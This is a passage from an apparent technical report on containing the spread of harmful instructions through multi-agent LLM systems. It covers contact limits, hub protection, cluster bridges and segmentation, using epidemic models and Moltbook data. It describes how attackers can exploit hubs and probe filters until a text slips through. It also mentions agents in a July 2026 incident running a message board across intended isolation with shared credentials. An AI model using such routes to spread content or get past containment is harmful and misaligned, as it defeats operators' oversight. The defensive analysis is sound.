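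The throttle also stopped machines from sending the worm but not from catching it, so its effect depended on how many machines had it. Without the throttle, Nimda infected all 16 machines in a network in just over 20 minutes. Installing it on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference to this time. With three quarters throttled, the worm reached about half of the machines in the same period and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. It could not spread when every machine had the throttle. The results for partial coverage suggest that a throttle may be much less effective in fleets where some agents run outside the operator's control.

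In preliminary tests by its inventors, the throttle appeared to have little effect on legitimate users. The researchers who tried the program reported no slowdown, and in recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network the throttle let most connections through without delay and mistook no legitimate traffic for a worm. In a later article on instant messaging, Williamson wrote that throttling "cannot stop the virus" but can slow and contain it until slower, more definite measures such as virus signatures arrive. He added that a throttle restrains users with long contact lists the most, which reduces the advantage a worm gets from hubs.

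### Limits on lifetime contacts

Slow worms can get past a rate limit because it restricts how fast a machine contacts others, but not how many it contacts in total. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005) proposed limiting the total instead. Each machine may contact at most M different addresses over a period of weeks or months. When it reaches the limit, the operator disconnects it, checks it for infection, and then resets its counter.

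In a branching process model, if each machine may make at most M contacts and each contact has a probability p of infecting another machine, an infected machine causes at most M × p infections on average. The worm is certain to die out if M is no more than 1/p. Code Red, a worm of 2001, tried random addresses, and about 360,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so 1/p was about 11,930. Hewlett-Packard's throttle allows one contact per second, and at that rate a machine makes 11,930 contacts in 3.3 hours. A slow version of Code Red that stayed on each machine longer than that could have spread despite the throttle.

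| What is spreading | Chance of infection per contact | Most lifetime contacts that keep R0 at or below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer, a worm of 2003 | 1 in 35,791 | 35,791 |
| Code Red | 1 in 11,930 | 11,930 |
| Harmful content, agents that adopt it 5% of the time | 1 in 20 | 20 |
| Harmful content, agents that adopt it 40% of the time | 2 in 5 | 2 |

For Code Red with ten machines infected at the start, Sellke and colleagues calculate that a limit of 10,000 addresses per machine would keep the total below 360 infected machines with 99% probability. A limit of 5,000 would keep it to 27 with 95% probability. A thousand simulated outbreaks at the higher limit closely matched the formula. To check whether a limit would disrupt normal use, they examined 30 days of traffic from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. They found that 97% of the machines had contacted fewer than 100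 addresses and the busiest about 4,000, so a monthly limit of 5,000 would not have interrupted any of them.

Such a generous limit works because a random address is almost never vulnerable, but agents write to other agents that exist and read their messages. At 40% adoption the limit is two contacts, which a coordinator exceeds when it assigns work to ten specialists. The same problem affects a defence that looks much stricter. *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) reports methods that can stop an infected machine after fewer than ten attempts, with very few false alarms. Nine attempts by Code Red would infect fewer than 0.001 machines on average, while nine messages from an infected agent at 40% adoption would infect 3.6 agents.

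Contact limits for agents are therefore practical only if the adoption rate is already low. Reducing it from 40% to 5%, through better models or a warning in the agents' instructions, raises the allowance from two contacts to 20, which is enough for the coordinator to do its job. The contact count must also persist across restarts. If each new session starts with a fresh budget while the agent's memory file still contains the harmful content, the agent's total contacts remain unlimited.

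Throttles also depend on infected machines behaving differently from healthy ones, and infected agents may not. The simulated assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* spread harmful content through documents that their users were already exchanging, so a limit on new recipients would not have detected anything unusual.

### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

People on WhatsApp, like agents in a team, mostly message contacts they already have. WhatsApp once let users forward a message to everyone in their address book. It later cut the limit to 20 chats and then to five, partly out of concern about viral misinformation. But a chat can be a group of up to 256 members, so five forwards can still reach 1,280 people.

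In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) simulated limits of 5, 20 and 256 forwards using the real membership of public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, with 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users in India alone. Lower limits slowed the spread, by a factor of about ten according to their results section and up to 100 according to their conclusion, but highly viral content still reached nearly everyone. This is partly because infected users never recover in the model, so R0 has no upper limit and restricting forwards can only delay the outcome. But when they gave the content a limited lifetime and allowed five forwards, content that circulated for 100 steps still reached more than half of the users. After 150 steps, nearly all users had usually passed it on.

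Evidence from actual use is mixed. In April 2020, WhatsApp limited users to forwarding a message to one chat at a time once five or more people had forwarded it. According to Techyes' *WhatsApp says its forwarding limits have cut the spread of viral messages*, the company then reported a 70% fall in "highly forwarded" messages, though nobody could tell how many of these had contained misinformation. Earlier, when users could forward a message to up to five chats at a time, Poynter (2019), a journalism institute, reported that circulation of misleading pictures about universities rose by 950% within 24 hours. Neither figure comes with a comparison group, so neither isolates the effect of the limit.

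WhatsApp's count also depends on its own labels. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 Brazilian political groups and found that users could easily get around the forwarding limits. The label for much-forwarded content was missing from 59% of the duplicated content that should have carried it, so a fall in labelled messages can overstate the fall in circulation.

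None of these studies measured how much the limits hindered legitimate senders. Meta's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* mentions politicians who objected and promised to fight for an increase from 20 recipients to 200. For agents, the problem of missing labels could be worse, because language models routinely summarize and rephrase what they read. When an agent passes on a harmful instruction in its own words, it creates a new message, so a counter attached to the original starts again at zero. A per-sender budget would still count the new message, but it would also have to count every reader of a shared file.

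## Which agents spread the most, and is it enough to protect them?

The contact limits above apply equally to every agent, but some agents infect far more others than the rest do. Epidemiologists call it superspreading when a small share of infected individuals causes most new infections. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* cites a review in which estimates of the share of people who caused 80% of COVID-19 infections range from 1% to 38%.

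Part of this unevenness is luck. If an outbreak grows from three infected agents to 20, those 20 have infected 17 others between them, an average of 0.85 each. Even if all 20 were equally infectious, about 43% of them would infect nobody by chance, and the fifth that infected the most others would cause about 55% of transmissions. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% infected nobody and the top fifth caused 69% of transmissions, so luck does not explain all of the unevenness. The biggest spreaders in those simulations were the assistants whose documents were read by the most other assistants.

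### How an agent becomes a hub

Some hubs exist by design, such as an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. In the setup that *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes, the agents below the orchestrator do not know about each other, so anything sent between them has to go through it. These agents also carry out the orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). An infected orchestrator can therefore reach many agents, and each is probably more likely to adopt what it receives than if a fellow agent had sent it.

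The orchestrator is also more likely to become infected. If each of ten specialists has a 2% chance of bringing back harmful content, the orchestrator has an 18% chance of receiving some.

Other hubs arise because many agents need the same thing. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports that the accounts with the most incoming links on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, include a service that connects agents securely and another that gives them a common interface to tools. Operators do not always plan their hubs. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved a coordinator agent among agents that were meant to work in isolation.

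A hub's many links make it more likely to catch harmful content and let it pass that content to more agents, which is why the formula for R0 contains the mean of k². An agent with 22 links has 11 times as many possible sources of harmful content as an agent with two.

The effect depends on the same agents having many links in both directions. Suppose all links run one way, each agent reads four others on average, and each link transmits with probability T = 0.15. An infection reaches an agent in proportion to the number it reads and leaves in proportion to the number that read it, so

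R0 = T × (mean of agents read × readers) / (mean number of readers)

If 10% of agents each read 22 others and have 22 readers, while the rest read two and have two readers, R0 is 1.95. If instead one tenth of the agents read 22 others but have two readers, and a different tenth read two others but have 22 readers, R0 falls to 0.45 with the same number of links. A widely read agent that reads few others is dangerous if an attacker reaches it directly, but it seldom catches an infection spreading between agents.

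In epidemiology, *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* makes a similar distinction between people who spread a disease because they have many contacts and people who are inherently more infectious. The first group also catches the disease more easily, so it tends to drive the early growth of an outbreak, which then slows as its members recover. Hub agents that operators merely reset can be infected again, so they do not drop out in this way.

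### How many agents need protection

In the earlier example of a population with two-way links, 10% of agents have 22 links, the rest have two, and R0 is 1.8 at T = 0.15. Now suppose the operator immunizes all the hubs, for instance with a more resistant model or a filter that works. The infection can only move between agents with two links. These hold 45% of all link ends, and each has one further link to offer, so

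R0 = 0.15 × 0.45 × 1 = 0.07

Immunizing the same number of agents at random removes a tenth of all possible infections and leaves R0 at 1.62. The operator would have to immunize 44% of agents at random to bring R0 down to 1.

Protecting 46% of the hubs, or fewer than one in 20 of all agents, is enough to lower the original 1.8 to 1, because hubs account for 1.73 of it. A defence that makes every hub 46% less likely to adopt the content has the same effect in this model.

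The advantage disappears when there are no hubs. In a population where every agent has four links, R0 is 1.5 at T = 0.5, and the operator has to immunize a third of the agents, whichever ones it chooses.

Scale-free networks, whose largest hubs grow with the network, are at the other extreme. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, found that immunizing random members of these networks cannot eradicate infections, even at unrealistically high coverage, but immunizing the most connected members can. In simulations of one such network in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, about 16% of members had to be immunized this way. The targeting doesn't have to be precise. According to *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, even a weak tendency to cure hubs more often than other members restores an epidemic threshold.

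### Finding hubs without a map

An operator who lacks a complete communication graph cannot rank agents by degree. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposed acquaintance immunization for this case. The operator picks agents at random and immunizes one randomly chosen contact of each. In the example population, a randomly picked agent is a hub 10% of the time, but a contact is a hub 55% of the time because hubs hold 55% of all link ends.

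Suppose the operator makes p picks per agent in the population. A neighbour with k links then fails to name a given agent with probability e^(−p/k). If ν is the average of this probability over all link ends, an agent with k links goes unprotected with probability νᵏ, which falls quickly as k rises. At 12 picks per 100 agents, ν is 0.97, so 94% of agents with two links remain unprotected but only about half of the hubs do. By Cohen and colleagues' formula, that is just enough to bring R0 down to 1.

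| Who gets protection first | Share needed at T = 0.15 | Share needed at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 4.6% | 9.5% |
| Random contacts of random agents | 10% | 31% |
| Random agents | 44% | 92% |

The last column is for content that every recipient adopts and passes on. All three strategies need more coverage in this case, and the operator can miss only about one hub in 20. A plan that works against mildly contagious content may therefore fail against an attacker who has tuned the content to the agents' model.

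In scale-free networks with exponents between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues calculate that acquaintance immunization needs to cover about a quarter of members, while random immunization would need to cover nearly all of them. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) describes a refinement that also uses only local information and performs nearly as well as full targeting. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) lists selection by betweenness among the most effective strategies when the whole graph is available. Betweenness measures how many of the shortest paths between other members pass through a given member.

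Agents are easier to survey than people because their messages leave logs. An operator can pick an agent at random, look up whose output it recently read, and protect one of those sources. When links are one-way, it matters that the operator protects a source rather than a recipient of the agent's messages, because a source has at least one reader and a recipient may have none. The method finds hubs only on channels that the logs record.

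### Protecting a hub or removing it

Disconnecting an orchestrator leaves its specialists without work, whereas immunizing it lets it keep handing out tasks. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) measured how removing members affects a network's connections. They generated a scale-free network and one whose members had similar numbers of links, each with 10,000 members and 20,000 links. Removing a random 5% of members from the scale-free network left the average distance between the others unchanged, but removing the 5% with the most links doubled it.

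As more nodes were removed in order of degree, the scale-free network broke into small fragments once about 18% of its nodes were gone. The more even network held together until about 28%. Real networks were more fragile. A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes fell apart after losing about 3% of them, and a sample of 325,729 web pages fell apart after losing about 6.7%.

A scale-free fleet keeps working when random agents fail, but for the same reason an infection can still spread when random agents are protected. Shutting down the hubs during an outbreak stops the infection but also much of the useful traffic, so it makes sense to protect the hubs beforehand.

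### When the attacker holds the hubs

Immunization assumes that hubs start out clean. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied hubs already occupied by attackers, called committed agents, that always promote the same option. Committed agents don't turn others into committed agents, so the experiment measures how a group loses an established convention rather than how an infection spreads.

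The agents play the naming game. When two linked agents meet, each says one of two words, and the meeting succeeds if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, which allows 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, the researchers had the probability that a given language model would choose each word. They used Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, with 11 pairs of words such as "tall" and "short". Looking up these probabilities takes much less computation than running the models, so the populations could have 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The tests with committed agents used 10,000.

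In those tests, every other agent started with a full memory of agreeing on one word, and the committed agents promoted the other. Passaro and colleagues looked for the critical share, the smallest share of committed agents at which the population switched in at least half of 200 runs. They used two graphs with hubs. In the uneven graph, agents averaged 8.6 links and the largest hubs had up to 100. In the nearly even graph, agents averaged 4.8 links and more than four fifths of them had four or five.

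| Position of the committed agents | Median critical share, uneven graph | Median critical share, nearly even graph |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

An attacker who controls the hubs of the uneven graph therefore needs about one sixth as many agents as one who controls random positions. Hubs never required more agents than random positions did, for any model, word pair or direction of change.

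The degree statistics suggest that the committed agents needed a fixed share of the conversations, which fewer agents could reach if they were hubs. Each conversation uses a randomly chosen link, so an agent with 50 links takes part in ten times as many conversations as an agent with five. On the uneven graph, the 2.6% of agents with the most links hold about 16% of all link ends, as do a random 16% of agents and the 34.9% with the fewest links. On the nearly even graph, the corresponding share is about 13%, whether the committed agents are the most linked, randomly chosen or the least linked.

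If so, limiting how often an agent may speak should make a hub position less valuable. Suppose every agent starts the same number of meetings, each with a random neighbour. The best-connected 2.5% of agents then take part in about five times as many meetings as the least-connected half, compared with 12.6 times when every link carries the same traffic. Passaro and colleagues did not test their committed agents under that rule.

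The critical share varied widely between models and words, which the medians don't show. The mean for hubs on the uneven graph is 9%, more than three times the median, because some conventions were very hard to overturn. A model's built-in preferences can also matter more than the attacker's position. With random placement on the same graph, the median critical share for Llama was 25.6% when the committed agents opposed the word the model tended to prefer and 0.1% when they promoted it. For two word pairs, Llama populations abandoned the established word without any committed agents.

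The game is also much simpler than office work. There are only two options, nobody gives reasons, and no agent can notice that a partner never changes its answer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. A current agent with a long memory might learn to discount a hub that never changes its answer, or might defer to it because it is the orchestrator, and we can't determine which from the naming game. The ordering of the three positions is more likely to hold in office work than the percentages are.

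### Hubs on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum whose rules allow only agents to post and vote, offers evidence about which hubs form when nobody assigns them. It opened on 28 January 2026. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from its first 12 days, written by 15,083 accounts. They drew a link from each commenter to the author of the post. Only about 1% of links were reciprocated. One account commented on posts by 3,473 others, while no author received comments from more than 423.

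The leading commenters and the leading authors were largely different accounts. When ranked by a measure that also weighs the importance of their partners, the top 20 commenters and the top 20 authors had no member in common. Senator_Tommy, for example, received comments from 288 other accounts and commented on 12. Some accounts did both, such as eudaemon_0, which received comments from 423 accounts and commented on 401.

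In an outbreak, an agent that comments on many authors' posts is probably a greater risk than a popular author that rarely comments. An agent normally has to read a post to write a relevant comment, so one that comments on thousands of authors' posts is exposed to thousands of possible sources of harmful content. Those authors, and anyone else who opens the threads, can then see its comments. The popular author also reaches many readers, but it has fewer chances to pick up harmful content unless it reads the replies to its own posts.

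*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal experiment of Albert and colleagues on a larger Moltbook collection of 39,924 accounts and 1.54 million comments. It measured how much of the largest connected group remained, ignoring the direction of links.

| Accounts removed | At random | Those with the most commenters first | Those that commented on the most authors first |
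|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Active commenters hold the network together more than popular authors do. Yet removing the top 10% of commenters still left 45% of the original group, about 18,000 accounts, connected in one piece. Protecting a tenth of the agents was more than enough in the two-population example, where everyone else had only two links, but on Moltbook highly contagious content could still reach a large group. Content that often fails to transmit would spread less easily there, though Sodano and colleagues did not simulate transmission.

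Ignoring the direction of links may also exaggerate the danger. Only 33.5% of accounts belonged to the largest group in which every member can reach every other by following links in their own direction. If content moved from authors to commenters but never the other way, an infection could circulate indefinitely only within that group and a few very small ones, though it could still spread to other accounts.

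*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that well-connected accounts mostly interact with poorly connected ones, which suggests that many peripheral accounts depend on hubs for their contacts. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds an average of 3.4 steps between two accounts, and nine between the most distant pair. Its accounts have about four links on average, whereas accounts in Sodano and colleagues' collection received comments from about 14 others on average. These figures differ because the teams collected their data at different times and in different ways.

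All of these studies cover comments but not silent reading, which may be the more common route of exposure. Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, so they undercount the links of the busiest accounts. They also could not verify that agents ran the accounts, because Moltbook, according to early reports, did little or no such verification itself.

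An account can easily become a hub on an open forum. One account wrote 120,969 of the comments that Sodano and colleagues collected, about 8% of the total. Starting early may also help. In Price and colleagues' data, the median account among the first quarter to post received 21 upvotes, compared with one in the last quarter, though the early accounts had more time to collect them. A company can choose its orchestrator and protect it in advance, but a forum's operator would have to identify new hubs as they form or cap how much any account can write.

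### Checkpoint or single point of failure

Hubs are also an efficient place to look for harmful messages because so much traffic passes through them. *MAS-Shield* (2025) scores agents by their position in the graph and audits the output of the highest-scoring ones first. If the output is harmless, the system skips the agents that contributed to it and moves on to the next important agent. If it finds a problem, it traces the messages back towards their origin. *BRA-Audit* (2026) inspects a limited number of individual messages and tool results instead of agents. Each inspection covers everything since the previous one, and if it finds a problem, the system can block, clean up or undo the affected work.

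In the star with 100 outer agents, a checkpoint at the centre can inspect every message. Without one, the spectral radius is 10, so by the mean-field estimate an infection grows when β/γ exceeds 0.1. A filter that stops 90% of harmful messages entering the centre lowers the radius to the square root of 10, about 3.2, and raises the threshold to about 0.32. Adding a second filter that stops 90% of harmful messages leaving the centre lowers the radius to 1 and raises the threshold to 1. In the ring of 101 agents, an operator would need filters on at least 51 agents, roughly every other one, to inspect every message.

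This calculation assumes that each message has an independent chance of getting caught, but a filter that misses a wording once will probably miss it every time. Suppose the hubs in the two-population example block 95% of harmful texts completely and the other 5% not at all. The average adoption rate at the hubs falls by 95%, which suggests an R0 of about 0.15, but R0 is actually 0.07 for the texts they block and 1.8 for the rest. An attacker who tries 14 unrelated texts has a better than even chance of finding one that gets through.

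Text that gets past the checkpoint can reach every agent the hub writes to. *OMNI-LEAK* similarly says that an orchestrator makes oversight clearer but creates a single point of control that has to stay reliable. Ordinary faults are also a risk, since a filter that wrongly blocks the orchestrator's messages halts the entire team.

Inspecting messages at a hub still makes strong sense if the system already has one, because leaving the hub unguarded keeps the same single point of failure and gives up the chance to catch harmful messages there. The case for creating a hub in order to inspect messages is weaker, because doing so turns many separate chances of failure into one, and the benefit depends on how well the filter works against an attacker who can test it. The inspector should also be a separate program that can only approve or block a message. If the orchestrator inspects its own incoming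 messages, the agent with the most recipients has to read every harmful text in full.

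## Do separate clusters with few links between them contain an infection?

Instead of protecting individual agents, an operator can divide them into clusters joined by only a few bridges. An infection may still take over the cluster where it starts. How much further it gets depends on how many other clusters each infected cluster goes on to infect. This cluster-level reproduction number is

R_cluster = s × B × T

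where s is the share of the cluster's agents that become infected, B is the number of outgoing bridges, each from a different agent, and T is the probability that an infected agent transmits the content over a bridge before it recovers.

Suppose 1,000 agents are divided into 20 clusters of 50. If an outbreak infects 80% of a cluster and T is 0.15, each bridge adds 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 to the expected number of other clusters that the cluster directly infects. That number stays below 1 with up to eight bridges per cluster and reaches 1.2 with ten. The third column applies the earlier formula for the expected total, 1/(1 − R0), to clusters instead of agents.

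| Outgoing bridges per cluster | Cluster-level reproduction number | Expected clusters infected | Expected agents infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 53 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 77 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 3.6 | 143 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1.2 | No limit | No limit |

At eight bridges the formula predicts 25 infected clusters, five more than exist. An infection would still often stop early, but a number just below 1 gives an operator almost no protection against a run of bad luck, so four bridges are much safer than eight.

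### What the estimate leaves out

Some omissions make the estimate too high. A message that crosses a bridge infects a single agent, and that infection may die out before it spreads. If all the agents in a cluster read one another, an outbreak that reaches 80% of them implies an R0 of about 2 inside the cluster. At that R0, half of first infections die out. Counting only the crossings that start an outbreak halves the cluster-level number and raises the limit to 16 bridges. The estimate also counts two bridges to the same cluster separately, although they can start only one outbreak there.

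Other omissions make the estimate too low. Bridges often connect lead agents, which have more links than the other agents in their cluster and so catch almost anything that circulates there. If every bridge agent becomes infected, eight bridges give 1.2 instead of 0.96. Reinfection can raise the estimate more. If operators only reset agents, and a bridge agent catches the content five times before the cluster is clean, the chance that it transmits over its bridge at least once is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. Two bridges per cluster are then enough to push the estimate above 1.

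### Invasion thresholds

Epidemiologists have studied the same problem in cities linked by travel. A disease with an R0 above 1 can spread within a city, but it reaches many cities only if enough infected people travel before each local outbreak ends. Colizza and Vespignani (2007), in *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems with heterogeneous coupling pattern*, call this minimum amount of travel the invasion threshold.

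The derivation treats cities as the members of a branching process. Suppose λ infected travellers arrive in a neighbouring city during an outbreak. Each one's line of infections dies out with probability 1/R0, so the chance of a new outbreak is 1 − (1/R0)^λ. A city with k neighbours can pass the disease to k − 1 of them, since one neighbour was its source. When R0 is only slightly above 1, the chance of a new outbreak is roughly λ × (R0 − 1), and averaging over all cities gives the formula in Colizza and Vespignani (2008), *Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks*:

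R* = (R0 − 1) × (mean of k² − mean of k) / (mean of k)² × s × pN/γ

Here R* is the reproduction number for cities, s is the share of a city infected in an outbreak, and pN/γ is the number of people who leave an average city in the time one infection lasts. The disease can invade a large share of the cities only if R* exceeds 1.

At R0 = 1.2, with four neighbours for every city, this takes 24 travellers. At R0 = 1.1 it takes 81, because outbreaks are smaller and arriving infections die out more often. These numbers don't depend on city size, so a larger city can spread the disease at a lower rate of travel per person. If 90% of cities have two neighbours and 10% have 22, the mean is still four, but six travellers are enough at R0 = 1.2. An uneven network of clusters therefore needs stricter limits on travel between clusters than an even one with the same number of connections.

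Colizza and Vespignani conclude that cutting travel by 90% would not bring modern transport networks below the threshold for realistic diseases. They assume a very simple pattern of travel and say a precise calculation would need a more complicated one.

An operator who moves an agent to another team with its memory intact may move an infection with it. Suppose each of the 20 clusters has four neighbours that receive such transfers, and R0 is 2 inside each cluster. The simplified formula is unreliable when R0 is that far above 1, but the full equation puts the threshold at about three transfers out of each cluster of 50 in the time one infection lasts. A diagram of who may message whom would not show these transfers. Clearing an agent's memory before moving it removes this route.

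### Shortcuts

The spread of an infection depends on where bridges lead as well as how many there are. Suppose 20 clusters form a ring, with bridges only between neighbours, and an infected cluster has a 70% chance of infecting each neighbour. After the first cluster, each infected cluster has only one new neighbour to infect. If clusters cannot be reinfected, the infection reaches between five and six clusters on average. If the operator then pairs off the clusters at random and connects each pair, this adds ten connections. Each newly infected cluster then has two others to infect, so the cluster-level number is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and the infection can grow.

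Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz made such shortcuts famous in 1998 with a model that replaced a few local links with random long-range ones. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite their work for the prediction that a few long-range links greatly change how things spread. They tested teams of four to six agents for a related danger, the leakage of private data. One agent held the data and another tried to extract it over up to ten rounds of conversation. The data leaked most in complete graphs and in stars whose outer agents were also linked in a ring, and least in chains and trees. The result fits their advice to restrict hubs and shortcuts, but it is only indirect support for separating clusters because the teams were too small to contain real ones.

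In an office, shortcuts tend to arise for good reasons. For example, an engineer lets the billing agents read the support team's notes for one urgent case, and nobody removes the permission afterwards. A list of permitted pairs of clusters, with an expiry date on every exception, would catch this shortcut, whereas a limit on the number of bridges per cluster would allow it.

### Protecting the bridges

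An operator who needs the bridges can immunize the agents at their ends. In the 20-cluster example with ten bridges each, immunizing two bridge agents per cluster, 40 in total, leaves each cluster with eight open bridges and lowers the number from 1.2 to 0.96. Immunizing two random agents per cluster would lower it only to about 1.1.

*Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure* (Salathé and Jones, 2010) compares immunizing people who link communities with immunizing those who have the most links. It simulates diseases from which people recover permanently, both on artificial networks of dense communities joined by random links and on friendship data from five American universities. In the artificial networks with strong communities, the number of links a person had was a poor guide to whether they connected communities. When few people could be immunized, choosing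 those who lay on the largest number of shortest paths between others prevented more infections than choosing those with the most links. A measure based on random walks, which also counts longer paths, did best overall.

These measures require a complete map of the network. Salathé and Jones devised a method for operators without one that needs only local information. It starts at a random member and follows random links until it reaches somebody with no more than one link back to the members already visited. The method marks that person for immunization because they probably belong to a different community. It mostly did better than immunizing random contacts of random members, and rarely did worse.

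The exception was networks with extremely strong communities, where outbreaks hardly ever left the community in which they began. Immunizing the bridges achieved little in these networks, while immunizing random contacts at least protected some well-connected members of each community. This suggests that an operator of a multi-agent system should protect bridges first if the cluster-level number is near or above 1, and add any further protection inside the clusters once it is far below 1.

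### Containment or only delay

Separate clusters can contain an infection, but they may only delay it. In the same simulations, infections in networks with strong communities either died out locally or spread through the communities almost one after another, causing large epidemics that lasted a long time.

Containment depends on whether somebody clears an infected cluster before the content crosses a bridge. Suppose every cluster has eight bridges, and each bridge transmits on average once per 100 hours while the agent at its near end is infected. If all eight bridge agents stay infected until an operator clears the whole cluster after ten hours, each bridge has a 9.5% chance of transmitting, so the cluster-level number is 8 × 0.095 = 0.76. If clearing takes 24 hours, the number is 1.7. If nobody clears the cluster, every bridge eventually transmits, and having fewer bridges only delays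 the spread.

Containment therefore requires a cluster-level number well below 1, a cleanup that lasts, and no steady supply of new infections from outside. An attacker who plants the same text on a website that all 20 clusters read can reach every cluster without using the bridges.

Delay is still valuable if an operator uses the time to notice the infection and cut links. In the example, the first crossing happens after an average of 12.5 hours with eight bridges and 25 hours with four. But slow spread is also harder to notice. Salathé and Jones point out that the rate of new cases can be very low in such epidemics. An alarm that reacts to a sudden jump in odd behaviour across the fleet might therefore never go off.

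A standing firebreak gives a firmer guarantee. If the operator divides the 20 clusters into four groups of five and allows no links between groups, an infection that starts in one group can infect at most 250 agents, however contagious it is. This limit applies only to spread from a single source, and only if the effective graph has no unplanned channels between the groups.

### Which agents belong together

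Clustering agents by task is a natural starting point because agents on the same job exchange the most messages, so the clusters need few links between them. But this may put the agent that reads customers' emails in the same cluster as the agent that issues refunds. An infection that enters through an email could then reach the refund agent and do damage without leaving the cluster.

Clustering by privilege separates these two. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a strict version for systems in which agents delegate work to other agents. Each agent may use only resources that the agent delegating to it may use. It also has a budget for potential damage, which the system deducts from before every action. The paper proves that the resources within an agent's reach can never grow as work passes down the chain, so a compromised agent can do no more damage than its own permissions and remaining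 budget allow.

The theorem limits what the compromised agent does itself, but other agents can still act on its output with their own permissions. *Airlock* (2026), which describes a system for containing such damage, notes that bad output can spread from task to task without any later agent exceeding its permissions. An operator therefore has to limit both privileges, to reduce the harm per infected agent, and bridges, which determine how many agents become infected.

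A third option is to cluster agents by exposure to outside content. Agents that read web pages, emails and uploaded files form one cluster and have no access to payments or customer records. This addresses malicious instructions most directly, because they usually arrive in that content. It does less to stop an unsafe plan that an agent inside the protected cluster comes up with on its own.

The bridges from an exposed cluster need the most care. If the exposed agents can read the protected ones but not the reverse, outside content cannot reach the protected cluster over these bridges, but the exposed agents cannot deliver their results either. A compromise is to let them return only fixed fields, such as a date, an amount or one option from a list. These fields have no room for an instruction, though they can still contain false information.

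Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the same choice in *How we contain Claude across products*. A subordinate agent can read untrusted material and return structured facts instead of the raw text. The main agent may then trust those facts more than the original document because they came from another agent in the system. A bridge agent should label its results with their outside source, and the receiving cluster should treat them as no more reliable than that source.

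Shared memory can bypass all these arrangements. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, July 2026), a survey, sorts failures by which of an agent's boundaries breaks first: the one with the user, tools, execution, other agents or the wider environment. At the boundary between agents, it lists a progression from bad messages to bad agents to bad shared state, which is much harder to undo. The survey suggests that separate memories, separate privileges and monitoring of the communication graph may last longer than general filters on text, though this is a judgement from many separate studies. A simpler argument for giving each cluster its own memory store is that an operator can wipe one store without touching the other 19.

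Each cluster also needs its own credentials, the passwords and keys that give its agents access to services. According to *Airlock*, the agents in the July 2026 incident ran their message board using shared package repository credentials that they held legitimately. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes a narrower kind of identity, an account that serves a single purpose, has only the permissions it needs, and belongs to no human user.

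### Lessons from network segmentation

Companies have long used network segmentation, which divides a computer network into zones and restricts traffic between them. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) says that segmentation limits damage but calls it "a backstop". It mainly recommends that every service check callers' identities and accept connections only from those its policy names. For example, a compromised build server should not be able to query the customer database, wherever that server sits in the network.

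A zone protects its members only as long as the intruder stays outside. According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by a company that sells access controls, attackers pass through a network boundary if the services behind it accept any caller. Clusters of agents have the same weakness if their members trust every message from inside the cluster, because an intruder then has to cross the boundary only once for the other agents to trust it.

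Anthropic also warns against barriers that only make an attack tedious, such as rate limits and extra steps, because an attacker with AI tools can work through them patiently. It prefers removing a network path to making it inconvenient. For clusters, this favors standing firebreaks over bridges with a low transmission rate, since the low rate may depend on the attacker giving up.

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which announces a longer guide on agents, starts from the assumption that a breach has already happened. The guide recommends permissions for each task separately and protection of agents' memory against planted content, and grades its controls in three tiers. In Pomerium's summary, isolation by identity belongs to the lowest tier and a separate sandbox for each agent to the middle one. (A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and networks a program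 can reach.)

Many organizations would struggle to reach even the lowest tier. In the newsletter Resilient Cyber, a security practitioner with experience in the American public sector judges that most are still in the first two of the four stages of the US government's zero-trust model, years after its publication.

Anthropic's account of its products offers evidence on how well such barriers work, although it concerns barriers around single agents. Standard isolation software, which engineers had hardened for years against capable attackers, proved dependable. The failures came from parts that Anthropic had built itself.

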